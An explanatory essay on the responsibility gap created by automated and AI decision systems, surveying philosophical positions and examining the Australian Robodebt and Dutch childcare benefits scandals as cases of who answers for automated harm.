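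Thompson thinks that we can usually find more individual responsibility than organisations admit if we reject some common excuses. One of these is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If this excuse clears the first official, it also clears her replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. But Thompson also thinks that the harm may be far greater than everyone's individual faults put together. He therefore wants organisations to appoint independent and knowledgeable overseers to look for flaws in how the organisation works, so that if they fail to do so, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster.

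Sometimes nobody is officially held responsible because people did not want to find out who was at fault. Thompson's example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. One of its chairmen later explained that listing culprits would have broken up the commission. An inquiry into the agency's 2,000 refusals might avoid naming anyone for similar reasons, and its report would then be poor evidence that nobody was at fault.

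### Four responsibility gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the debate has treated several problems as one. Matthias and Sparrow are concerned with culpability, meaning that someone deserves blame for a wrong. The agency has a culpability gap if its system gradually starts refusing people with variable conditions and everyone involved has a good excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who expect to have an excuse will take less care, and that the public will look for a scapegoat, such as the clerk whose name is on the letters.

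A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another. One example is a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis because it came from an opaque system. An officer at the agency is in the same position if she refuses a claim because the software marked it "probably ineligible" and a colleague asks her why. She may have done nothing wrong, but she can no longer fully answer for her own work.

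The public accountability gap concerns what public bodies owe to citizens. Officers who met claimants in person used to have some discretion over individual cases. Automation moves much of that discretion to the software engineers and data analysts who turn the rules into code, many of whom work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who were unable or unwilling to explain the failures of welfare systems they ran for American states. If a parliamentary committee asks a welfare agency's director why refusals have doubled, she may be unable to explain because the developer treats the scoring method as a trade secret.

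The fourth gap is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm before it happens. Some people don't realise they have this duty. An engineer might notice that the form has no space for bad days and assume this is the agency's business. Others know their duty but lack the skill or determination to fulfil it, like an officer who suspects the system is wrong but has a target to meet. This is the most useful of the four gaps to know about for an organisation that hasn't automated anything yet, because it can train the officer and tell the engineer whom to warn.

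The four gaps need different remedies. Publishing the scoring method would help the director answer the committee, but the engineer would still be convinced that the form was someone else's responsibility.

### A formal definition

In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, the logicians Jiang and Naumov (2025) define responsibility counterfactually. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if she could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can produce a bad outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

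One of their examples is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many American states, a prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support his petition. If the board rejects an innocent man's petition, the governor can't save him, because he can't overrule the board. But the board's support would not have guaranteed the man's survival either, because the governor might still have refused. On this definition, neither the board nor the governor is responsible for his death.

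Suppose three officials at the agency vote on whether to refuse a claim that they ought to approve. Two votes decide the matter, and all three vote to refuse. If they vote at the same time, none of them could have guaranteed approval, because the other two could have outvoted her. So nobody is responsible for the refusal.

It makes a difference if the officials vote in turn, each knowing the earlier votes. The claimant can lose in four ways. For each, the table shows who could have guaranteed approval, and which of them remain if a model replaces the third official and only people can be responsible.

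| Votes in order | Who could have guaranteed approval | Which people could have, if a model votes third |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, refuse, refuse | Nobody | Nobody |
| Refuse, refuse, approve | Nobody | Nobody |
| Refuse, approve, refuse | Third voter | Nobody |
| Approve, refuse, refuse | Second and third voters | Second voter |

When three officials vote in turn, two of the four possible refusals leave nobody responsible. If a model replaces the last official, three do. Replacing the first official instead adds no such cases, because the first voter can never guarantee approval on her own.

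Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for an AI system's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers. This would make the agency responsible in the third case, but that result doesn't follow from their definition, because the director who installed the model couldn't have guaranteed approval by keeping the third official, who might also have voted to refuse.

In a second paper, *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov look for someone who is responsible for the gap itself. When three officials vote in turn and all refuse the claim, each of the first two could have prevented the gap. If either had voted to approve, someone would have been responsible for any refusal that followed. If a model casts the last vote, only the first official could have made sure of that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each participant acts once, in turn, then repeatedly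 asking who is responsible for the remaining gap always leads to someone eventually. But this is an odd sort of blame, because the definition faults the official only for leaving nobody responsible, when her real fault was voting to refuse a disabled person support.

The definition seems too demanding. Even a looser test, which asks whether one official could have changed the result given how the others voted, has a strange consequence. If two officials vote to refuse and one to approve, either of the two could have changed the result. If all three vote to refuse, none of them could, so an extra wrongdoer clears the other two. Thompson avoids this by counting an action as a cause if it would have been necessary without the others that were enough to produce the outcome. Without any one of the three votes, the other two are both necessary, so all three officials are responsible. If a model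 replaces one of them, the other two are still responsible.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, similarly argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in joint actions. The voting example supports them by showing that a gap can result from how responsibility is defined, and that a different definition can close it without any change in what the officials did.

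### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and argue that for some combinations of people and AI systems, no fair way of assigning responsibility exists. They treat responsibility for an outcome as a quantity to divide among everyone involved, including the AI systems, and they set four conditions, or axioms:

- **Attributability:** only those who made a causal difference to the outcome can have a share.
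- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share can exceed the probability with which she could foresee the outcome.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one participant must have a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns loops in which people and AI systems influence each other. For example, one model at the agency might sort the claims, a second might recommend decisions, and an officer's corrections might immediately change how the first model sorts. Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI system an autonomy score between 0 and 1. The score is how often the system acts in ways its human supervisor would not approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let *a* be the lowest score in the loop and *n* the number of participants, counting both people and AI systems.

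The proof first argues that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*, because everyone's prediction depends on a system that is partly independent of them. By the Foreseeability Bound, no share can then be larger than 1 − *a*. Attributability rules out anyone outside the loop, so the shares add up to *n*(1 − *a*) at most. Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

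*a* > 1 − 1/*n*

For the officer and two models, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each of them can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90%, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. The proof doesn't use Non-Vacuity.

Tibebu and Shemtaga apply the formula to three invented cases. A hospital system scores 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.67. A group of trading systems scores 0.62 and would cross the same threshold with slightly more autonomy. In the third case, officials review the output of AI systems that don't react to them, so there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random combinations of people and AI systems, and all of them behaved as the formula predicts. This checked the mathematics, but they have not measured the autonomy of any real system.

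If the theorem is right, audits can't help above the threshold unless they lead to a less autonomous system. If AI systems can't bear responsibility at all, the problem arises well below the threshold. The hospital's loop contains one physician and two AI systems. The physician can take at most 82.5% of the responsibility, so at least 17.5% would belong to no person, even though, by the formula, the hospital is safely below the threshold.

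A critic would most naturally reject Completeness, because responsibility doesn't have to be a fixed total divided among people. If two people together push a car off a cliff, each may be fully to blame, and a third person's help wouldn't reduce their guilt. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom partly by citing joint and several liability, which lets a court make each of several wrongdoers pay for all of the harm they caused together. But that rule counts against the axiom, because it lets the shares add up to far more than 100%. They also concede that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome.

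The Foreseeability Bound is no more secure. If an officer rolls a die for each claim and refuses the claim when she gets a six, she alone causes the refusal, but she could foresee it with a probability of only one in six. The axiom therefore limits her share of the responsibility to about 17%, and Completeness requires that someone bear the other 83%. Nobody else is involved, so the axioms conflict even in a case with no AI system and an obvious culprit.

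The first step of the proof also has a problem. It limits how much information one participant has about another's behaviour, and then treats this as a limit on how probable she can judge the outcome to be. The two limits differ when an outcome is common. An officer who knows that the system wrongly refuses four in five claimants with variable conditions can be 80% confident that it will wrongly refuse the next one, however independently it decides.

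## Is the responsibility gap real, and is it always bad?

An officer who knows how often a system goes wrong and uses it anyway seems well placed to answer for its mistakes. This is one reason many philosophers reject Matthias's and Sparrow's conclusion that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes people who doubt the gap exists, people who accept it but see little cause for concern, and people who consider it a real problem.

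### Flexible practices

Tigard (2020), who regards moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process, denies the gap most directly in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame either, then it is a mistake to demand someone to blame, so there is still no gap.

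Tigard describes the flexibility in a later article, *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*. We hold people responsible partly to tell them what we expect and to improve their future behavior. This works only if they can understand us and respond, so we adjust our approach when they lack those abilities or have them in an unusual form. For example, a parent corrects a four-year-old who hits her brother, but doesn't blame the child the way they would blame an adult.

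*Find the Gap* accepts much of this, including that we can make sense of people's responsibility even though they often lack full knowledge or control of what they do. But it objects that Tigard doesn't explain what justifies the flexible practices. The benefits agency could respond to every wrong refusal by reprimanding the clerk whose name is on the letter. That would be flexible, and there would always be someone to blame, but it would be unfair. *Find the Gap* looks for the missing justification in the work of Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who hold that practices of blame are justified because they help people become more responsible. By that standard, reprimanding the clerk achieves nothing, while questioning the director about her tests might lead her to test the next system better.

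The dilemma also overlooks that a demand can be reasonable even if nobody can meet it, as when a bankrupt firm owes a builder his wages. A claimant who wants someone to answer for the refusal of her claim may be in the same position because, unlike in the lightning case, the agency chose to replace an officer who could have answered.

### Answering for a known risk

Another way to deny the gap is to reject the requirement of control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she is responsible for the injury because she knew that a seizure was possible, weighed the risk against her wish to drive and got into the car.

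On this view, a person who deploys an unpredictable system is in the same position as the driver. Like Thompson's executives, she is responsible if she knew, or should have known, what kinds of harm to expect. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also reaches the opposite conclusion from Sparrow about child soldiers, because if an officer armed a child who then killed civilians, we would surely blame the officer.

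The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a military commander who can't control the harm a weapon does can still control the risk of that harm, as Oimann and Tollon report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025).

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues for a stronger conclusion, but less convincingly. It calls the gap a "mirage" because AI systems can't bear any responsibility, and infers that designers, deployers and operators must bear all of it. But Matthias also accepted that machines can't bear responsibility, and this doesn't show that some person must.

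The argument from risk has limits. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. There may also be nobody left who took the risk. Leibo and colleagues, for example, imagine a community that comes to trust an AI system to settle a certain kind of dispute and keeps using it long after its owner has gone. Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that even without a gap in blame, gaps remain in accountability and in the active duty to prevent harm.

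Knowingly taking a risk doesn't always make someone a candidate for blame, either. A surgeon knows that a few patients die even in routine operations. If she operates well and a patient dies, she owes his family an answer when they ask what happened, but few people would think of punishing her.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2025) builds on this kind of case in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI creates too much responsibility, not too little. He means a kind of responsibility he calls "strict moral answerability". Someone is strictly answerable for a harm if she caused it, or helped to cause it, and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if she fulfilled the obligation perfectly and was just unlucky.

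His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener's argument about him has five steps:

1. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians.
2. This driver took every reasonable precaution and hit the child anyway.
3. When we fail to achieve what we had reason to achieve, the reason doesn't disappear. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing.
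4. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that their child's death was bad luck and nothing to do with him.
5. The next best thing therefore includes answering the parents when they ask him about it.

The third step comes from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A father who had reason to take his children to the beach today, and couldn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver can't make up for the death in that way, but he can explain what happened, acknowledge his part in it and assure the parents that he took care. His answer may be just that he did his best and couldn't have prevented it.

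Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a proof. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. The parents can demand something from the driver that they can't demand from a passer-by, even though the passer-by also owes them kindness. This counts against a critic who might say that the driver owes them only kindness.

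AI systems put more people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it.

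Each of them answers for the whole crash. Kiener takes this view from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, and it is another reason to reject the Completeness axiom in Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem. A smaller contribution may weaken a person's duty to answer but doesn't remove it. But someone whose fault didn't contribute to the crash doesn't have to answer for it. If Carol's backup software would have caused the crash but Dan's settings caused it first, only Dan has to answer.

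With so many people answerable, holding them all responsible is impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. If forty people contributed to the benefits agency's system and it wrongly refused 2,000 claims, having each of them answer for every refusal would take 80,000 conversations.

The charge of injustice is weaker than Kiener suggests. He himself says that it may be right to start with the people who bear more responsibility. A director who approved a system has more to explain than an engineer who checked its date format, so starting with the director isn't arbitrary.

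The more serious problem for the claimant is that none of the forty considered her claim, so none can give reasons for refusing it. Kiener's answerability concerns a person's part in causing a harm, which is less than the answerability an officer had for her own decision.

Critics may also object that the gap remains because nobody is to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is both needed and missing, and he sees no need for blame where people have a fair and workable way of answering to one another. Blame can still follow if their answers reveal carelessness.

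### Gaps that may not matter

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is willing to grant that gaps exist but doubts that they do much harm. He defines a gap as a case where a system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did.

Königs argues that no responsibility gap can arise when someone acts carelessly or maliciously. Suppose an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted what it would do, but she is plainly to blame. Königs challenges those who believe in the gap to say what behaviour a machine's autonomy does excuse, if it doesn't excuse hers.

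Because of the same restriction, gaps should not encourage people to be careless. Anyone who skips the tests still faces blame, punishment and claims for compensation. Only people who took proper care escape these, and they have already done what the threat of blame was supposed to make them do. This argument is convincing as long as others can tell who took care. If the agency kept no record of its tests, a negligent director could claim that nobody could have foreseen the fault, and she would have less reason to take care next time.

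Königs also rejects Sparrow's argument from respect for the enemy. He argues that respect can be shown in other ways, such as a monument or a minute's silence, and that saving a single life matters more than sending the right message. He thinks the same reasoning applies outside war. If a benefits system cut an agency's wrong decisions from 2,000 to 1,000, a claimant could hardly complain that the agency should have kept human officers to show her respect.

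Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction. A hurricane far out at sea may trouble nobody, but the word "calamity" already implies that somebody is troubled. Champagne thinks "responsibility gap" likewise implies a problem, because we value being able to hold people responsible and "gap" means that we can't.

Königs foresaw this objection. He says that if a gap is problematic by definition, then his claim is simply that there are no gaps. That makes much of the dispute verbal, but not all of it. The agency's lower error rate would show that a system nobody answers for is worth having. But the 1,000 people it still refuses wrongly have lost someone to question, and the agency would still have a reason to reduce that loss.

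Champagne also complains that Königs hasn't taken autonomy seriously. Champagne quotes a 2023 dissertation in which Huzeyfe Demirtas compares a soldier who deploys an AI weapon with one who shoots an arrow into a war zone. If the archer took all reasonable precautions and the arrow kills someone it shouldn't have, he isn't responsible, and Demirtas sees nothing new or troubling in the AI case. Champagne prefers a comparison with the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, in which a revolver fires cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction. An arrow can only go astray, but a truly autonomous machine can work exactly as intended and still choose to do harm, which no precaution by its maker could rule out.

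This supports Champagne's advice not to release such machines unless someone has agreed beforehand to answer for them. But the autonomy he means resembles free will, and he says nobody has yet built a robot with it. The benefits system is like neither such a robot nor Sparrow's imagined aircraft.

Other philosophers also think AI has added little. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that AI's responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that people have also claimed to find gaps in governments and corporations. He defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we intuitively think we should.

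A shipwreck shows why that definition matters. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after its crew had left the doors open. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* treats the disaster as a case with several responsible people, where the only difficulty is establishing who was responsible for what. *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps* uses the same sinking as the basis for an imagined wreck in which all the individual faults together don't amount to full responsibility for the deaths. If that is a responsibility gap, such gaps are much older than AI, though their age doesn't make them harmless.

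### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that we should sometimes want a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which no decision can satisfy every moral obligation. A doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80. Whichever patient she saves, she will feel that she has wronged the other, and Danaher thinks this feeling is reasonable. Following Williams, he compares it to giving up a summer in New York for a holiday in Aruba, where you can enjoy the holiday and still wish you had been in New York.

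People cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there is no real conflict, passing the choice to someone else, or making it and living with the guilt. Passing it on moves the distress to another person. Danaher mentions the people who review violent and abusive posts for Facebook, which spares the rest of us a traumatic job. A machine feels no such distress, so giving it the choice could spare everyone. But this works only if we stop looking for a person to blame for what it decides.

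The obvious objection is that someone still chose to use the machine. Ezio Di Nucci argues that a hospital's managers remain responsible for how it divides its budget even if they let a system do it. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless whatever the outcome. For example, two farmers who disagree about how to share a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, and they aren't responsible for where she draws the boundary. The comparison doesn't fully support his reply, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator for her reasons.

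Organisations might also call any awkward decision tragic to avoid responsibility for it. Danaher acknowledges this danger and wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a decision, whether the choice really is tragic and whether the system is reliable. He also suggests insurance funds to compensate people who suffer serious harm.

Another objection is that programming a system often forces its designers to spell out how they weigh one value against another, which could make the burden of choice heavier. Danaher responds that designers can sometimes build the system so that the weighing stays hidden. That may spare officials that burden, but it also prevents the people who lose out from learning why.

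In 2016 Danaher worried about what he called a "retribution gap". As Oimann and Tollon explain, he argued that people have an innate desire to punish someone for a harm, and that machines would increasingly leave that desire without a proper target. Steven Kraaijeveld replied that this desire is a poor guide to who deserves blame. Danaher's later position is closer to that reply, at least for tragic choices, since he now hopes that machines will weaken the habit of blaming. If the desire is innate, though, showing that it is misplaced won't make it fade. The public may blame whoever is nearest, and Danaher himself warns that people tend to blame the users of autonomous systems for failures those users couldn't have prevented.

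The argument covers only some of the benefits agency's decisions. Suppose the agency can pay to adapt 300 homes, but 1,000 claimants have equally strong cases. Any way of choosing the 300 will wrong somebody, and officials might reasonably want a lottery or a machine to choose. The argument doesn't cover a wrong refusal of disability support, because the claimant met the conditions, the agency should have paid her, and nobody else had to lose out.

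### Taking responsibility

Somebody might be able to close a gap by volunteering to take responsibility. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that AI creates gaps, and argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible simply by saying so. David Enoch had earlier made a similar proposal about the lorry driver, who in his view isn't responsible immediately after the accident but can and should take responsibility for it.

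Champagne and Ryan Tonkens want someone to declare that they accept responsibility before anyone switches the machine on. Tibebu and Shemtaga also mention Goetze's proposal that people answer for machines vicariously because they are morally entangled with them, somewhat as a parent might apologise for a child's behaviour.

The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. If the director had no control over a refusal, saying "I take responsibility" doesn't make her responsible. Kiener now has a reply that he lacked in 2022. If strict moral answerability exists, the director was already answerable, along with many others. Her declaration only gives the claimant permission to turn to her, so choosing her from among the forty is no longer unjust.

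The objection is stronger against some kinds of responsibility than others. A person can choose to become answerable and accountable, but can't choose to become culpable. A promise creates a duty that didn't exist before, and the director can promise to explain every refusal, reopen the bad ones and resign if there are too many. If she breaks that promise, she deserves blame for breaking it. But she can't make herself guilty of a past mistake that wasn't hers, just as an innocent person can't become a thief by confessing.

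A volunteer's declaration of responsibility is worth something only if the volunteer can find out what went wrong and put it right. If the agency paid a junior employee to accept responsibility for everything the system does, claimants would gain only a name to write to. The declaration also needs to be binding, because an official who can take responsibility at will might drop it when complaints arrive.

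### Being responsible and being held responsible

Oimann and Tollon argue that these disagreements continue a debate much older than AI, about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. One side thinks that facts about a person, such as her control over what happened, make her responsible, and that we are right to blame her only if she is. The other side thinks that our practice of resenting, blaming and thanking one another makes people responsible. Many philosophers trace this view to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*.

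Oimann and Tollon compared seven authors who write about the gap by whether they start from capacities, such as autonomy and control, or from our practices. Sparrow and Heather Roff start from capacities and believe in the gap. Danaher, Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich also start from capacities but are more sceptical. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices and see no gap. None of the seven starts from our practices and believes in the gap. The sample is small, though, and Oimann and Tollon classified the authors mainly by their vocabulary. Danaher is hard to classify because his retribution gap begins with a fact about human psychology.

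The pattern makes sense, however. If our practices make people responsible, a society that finds nobody to answer for its machines can change those practices, whereas if control makes people responsible, no reform can make the director responsible for something she couldn't control. Declaring her responsible may really make her so on the first view, if everyone agrees to it, but on the second it only gives her new duties.

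A problem with starting from our practices is that they might be wrong. Toddlers wouldn't become responsible just because most people began to blame them. Defenders of the view usually answer that blame must also be fitting. Oimann and Tollon point out that AI makes the problem more pressing, because a growing number of psychological studies have found that people are willing to blame robots. An author who treats blame as the source of responsibility has to explain why this blame doesn't make robots responsible. Authors who start from control can call it a mistake, but they still have to explain why so many people make it.

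### One wrongly refused claim

Suppose a claimant with multiple sclerosis walked 200 metres at her assessment but can't leave her bed three days a week. The form had no space to record those days, and the system refused her claim. The table applies the five positions to two versions of this case.

| Position | The developer had warned the director about variable conditions | No reasonable test would have revealed the fault |
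|---|---|---|
| There is no gap, because whoever knowingly takes a risk answers for it | The director answers and may deserve blame | The director answers if she should have expected errors of this kind; otherwise perhaps nobody does |
| Many people are answerable without fault | Everyone who contributed owes an answer, and the director may also deserve blame | Everyone who contributed owes an answer, and nobody deserves blame |
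| The gap is harmless | There is no gap, because the director was careless | Nobody deserves blame, and this is no great problem |
| Some gaps are welcome | This gap wouldn't be, because the choice wasn't tragic | The same |
| People can take responsibility | The director is to blame whatever she has declared | Whoever accepted responsibility owes the answer |

If the developer warned the director, the five positions hardly differ in practice, because she knew about the danger and went ahead. In either version, all five allow the agency to reopen the claim and pay the claimant.

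The three views differ when nobody was careless. Königs's view is that the agency should investigate whether anyone was careless, and that no serious moral problem remains once it has found that nobody was and has paid the claimant. Kiener would let the claimant question the analyst who copied the form, which could be useful because he may know what else the form leaves out. Tigard's flexible practices could allow her to question the director, but the agency would have to explain why that was fair.

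An agency that took responsibility in advance would also have to name a person, give her the power to reopen claims, and tell claimants how to reach her, all before it refused anyone. A director who had to sign such a commitment would have good reason to ask what the form omits before the first letters went out.

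## What happened when automated decisions harmed people?

Australia and the Netherlands have had to work out who answers when a benefits system harms many people. Inquiries in both countries questioned ministers and officials and left an unusually full record of what each government automated and who knew it was going wrong.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to reclaim benefits from people it accused of under-reporting their earnings. The scheme, known as Robodebt, raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

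People on working-age benefits in Australia report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The tax office has a figure for each person's annual earnings. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of figures long before Robodebt. If they didn't match, a compliance officer investigated and could contact the recipient, ask the employer for payroll records and work out what the person had earned in each fortnight. Officers had sometimes used averages too, and BTW Media points out that the method didn't originate with an algorithm.

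The department automated what happened after a mismatch. Australian newspapers reported in early 2017 that it had gone from about 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the process:

1. The system took a person's earnings for the year from the tax office's records.
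2. It divided them equally among the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with what she had reported for each fortnight in which she received benefit.
4. If the average was higher, the department invited her to prove that she had not under-reported her earnings.
5. If she didn't prove it, the department demanded the money back.

An example with invented benefit rates shows what goes wrong in the second step. A woman earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, which is A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports that she has no income. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The calculation is:

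average earnings = 26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

supposed overpayment = 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 a fortnight

supposed debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

She owes nothing. But another woman might have earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year and hidden it while she was on benefit. She really would owe A$5,850, and the tax office would hold the same annual total, A$26,000, for both women. That total can't show which of them was honest, so someone has to find out when each of them worked.

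The example is realistic. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later royal commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people who don't work standard full-time hours. He mentions students in particular, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year. A student who finishes her degree in November and starts work in January spends about half of the tax year on benefit and half in a job.

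### How the burden of proof moved

Officers had previously treated a mismatch as a reason to look for evidence, but Robodebt treated it as the evidence and required the recipient to refute it. The woman in the example would have to show that she earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights. The department pursued debts going back to the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips more than five years old from an employer that had since closed. The department could have required the employer to produce the records. If she had moved house and never saw the letter, or was too ill to deal with it, the department would treat her silence as a failure to disprove the debt.

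The department's decisions to demand the money were automated, and no officer had to look at the case first. The royal commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt*, 2023).

Some recipients fell deeply into debt, went without food or died by suicide, as SBS News reported in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices testified to the royal commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The commission concluded that the government had traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money", which Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final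 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

### Who knew that it was unlawful

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. It had a 2014 legal opinion that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and it told Human Services that the plan was unlawful. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The royal commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both and was central to drafting the proposal.

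By the end of 2016 the scheme was attracting public criticism, including suggestions that it was illegal. The department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry. Officials falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 opinion concerned an earlier plan, which they had since changed. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

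An ombudsman is a good example of the forum that accountability requires. In this case, the ombudsman asked questions but made things worse by believing the answers. For the next two years, the department could cite an independent finding in its favour.

Recipients who appealed to a tribunal sometimes won. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that many first-tier tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging. But the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, and the department didn't challenge them in a higher court, so each one cancelled only one person's debt and the department kept using the method. Staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the royal commission that she had warned senior managers, including the head of the department, that the debts were wrong.

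In 2018 a new head of Human Services raised doubts about the scheme's legality with the department's chief lawyer. The government stopped relying on averages only after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, said in September 2019 that parts of the method didn't comply with the law.

### Who answered in Australia

The government cancelled the debts, repaid what it had collected, and agreed to settle a class action for A$112 million on top of the refunds. The royal commission, which reported in July 2023, uncovered evidence that the settlement hadn't taken into account, and the victims' lawyers reopened it. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the unlawful debts.

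AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that compensation for false benefit debts is due before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a law in September exempting the payments from tax and income tests so that they wouldn't reduce anyone's benefits.

Penalties for individuals have been much lighter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in all. It could reprimand, fine or demote those still in the public service, but it couldn't punish those who had left. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had recommended changing the law so that disciplinary findings could cover former officials and heads of agencies.

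It had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that hundreds of people complained, and that an inspector found the decision flawed because the head of the anti-corruption body had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The investigation began in April 2025.

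In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission referred neither to prosecutors, because a criminal court can't use the admissions they made during the investigation, and the remaining evidence wasn't enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

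The commission cleared the other four. It cleared one of them, Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, because he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. Morrison blamed the officials. Monash Lens objects that any careful minister can escape blame this way by saying "I was not advised". The objection has some force, though a minister can't act on a warning his officials hid from him. It better supports requiring officials to put legal advice in writing before Cabinet decides, which the commission also recommended.

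### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax service pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance and settles the amount later, when it knows their income and the hours of care they used. Throughout the scandal, officials checked claims by asking parents for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. The service automated the earlier step of choosing whom to check.

From 2013 the Dutch tax service used a model that learned from past childcare benefit claims to score the risk that a new claim was incorrect, and it sent the claims with the highest scores to an official. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), by Amnesty International, reports that these officials received no information about why a claim had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful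 and discriminatory, and later fined the tax service €2.75 million. The model served as decision support, since an official still handled the claim.

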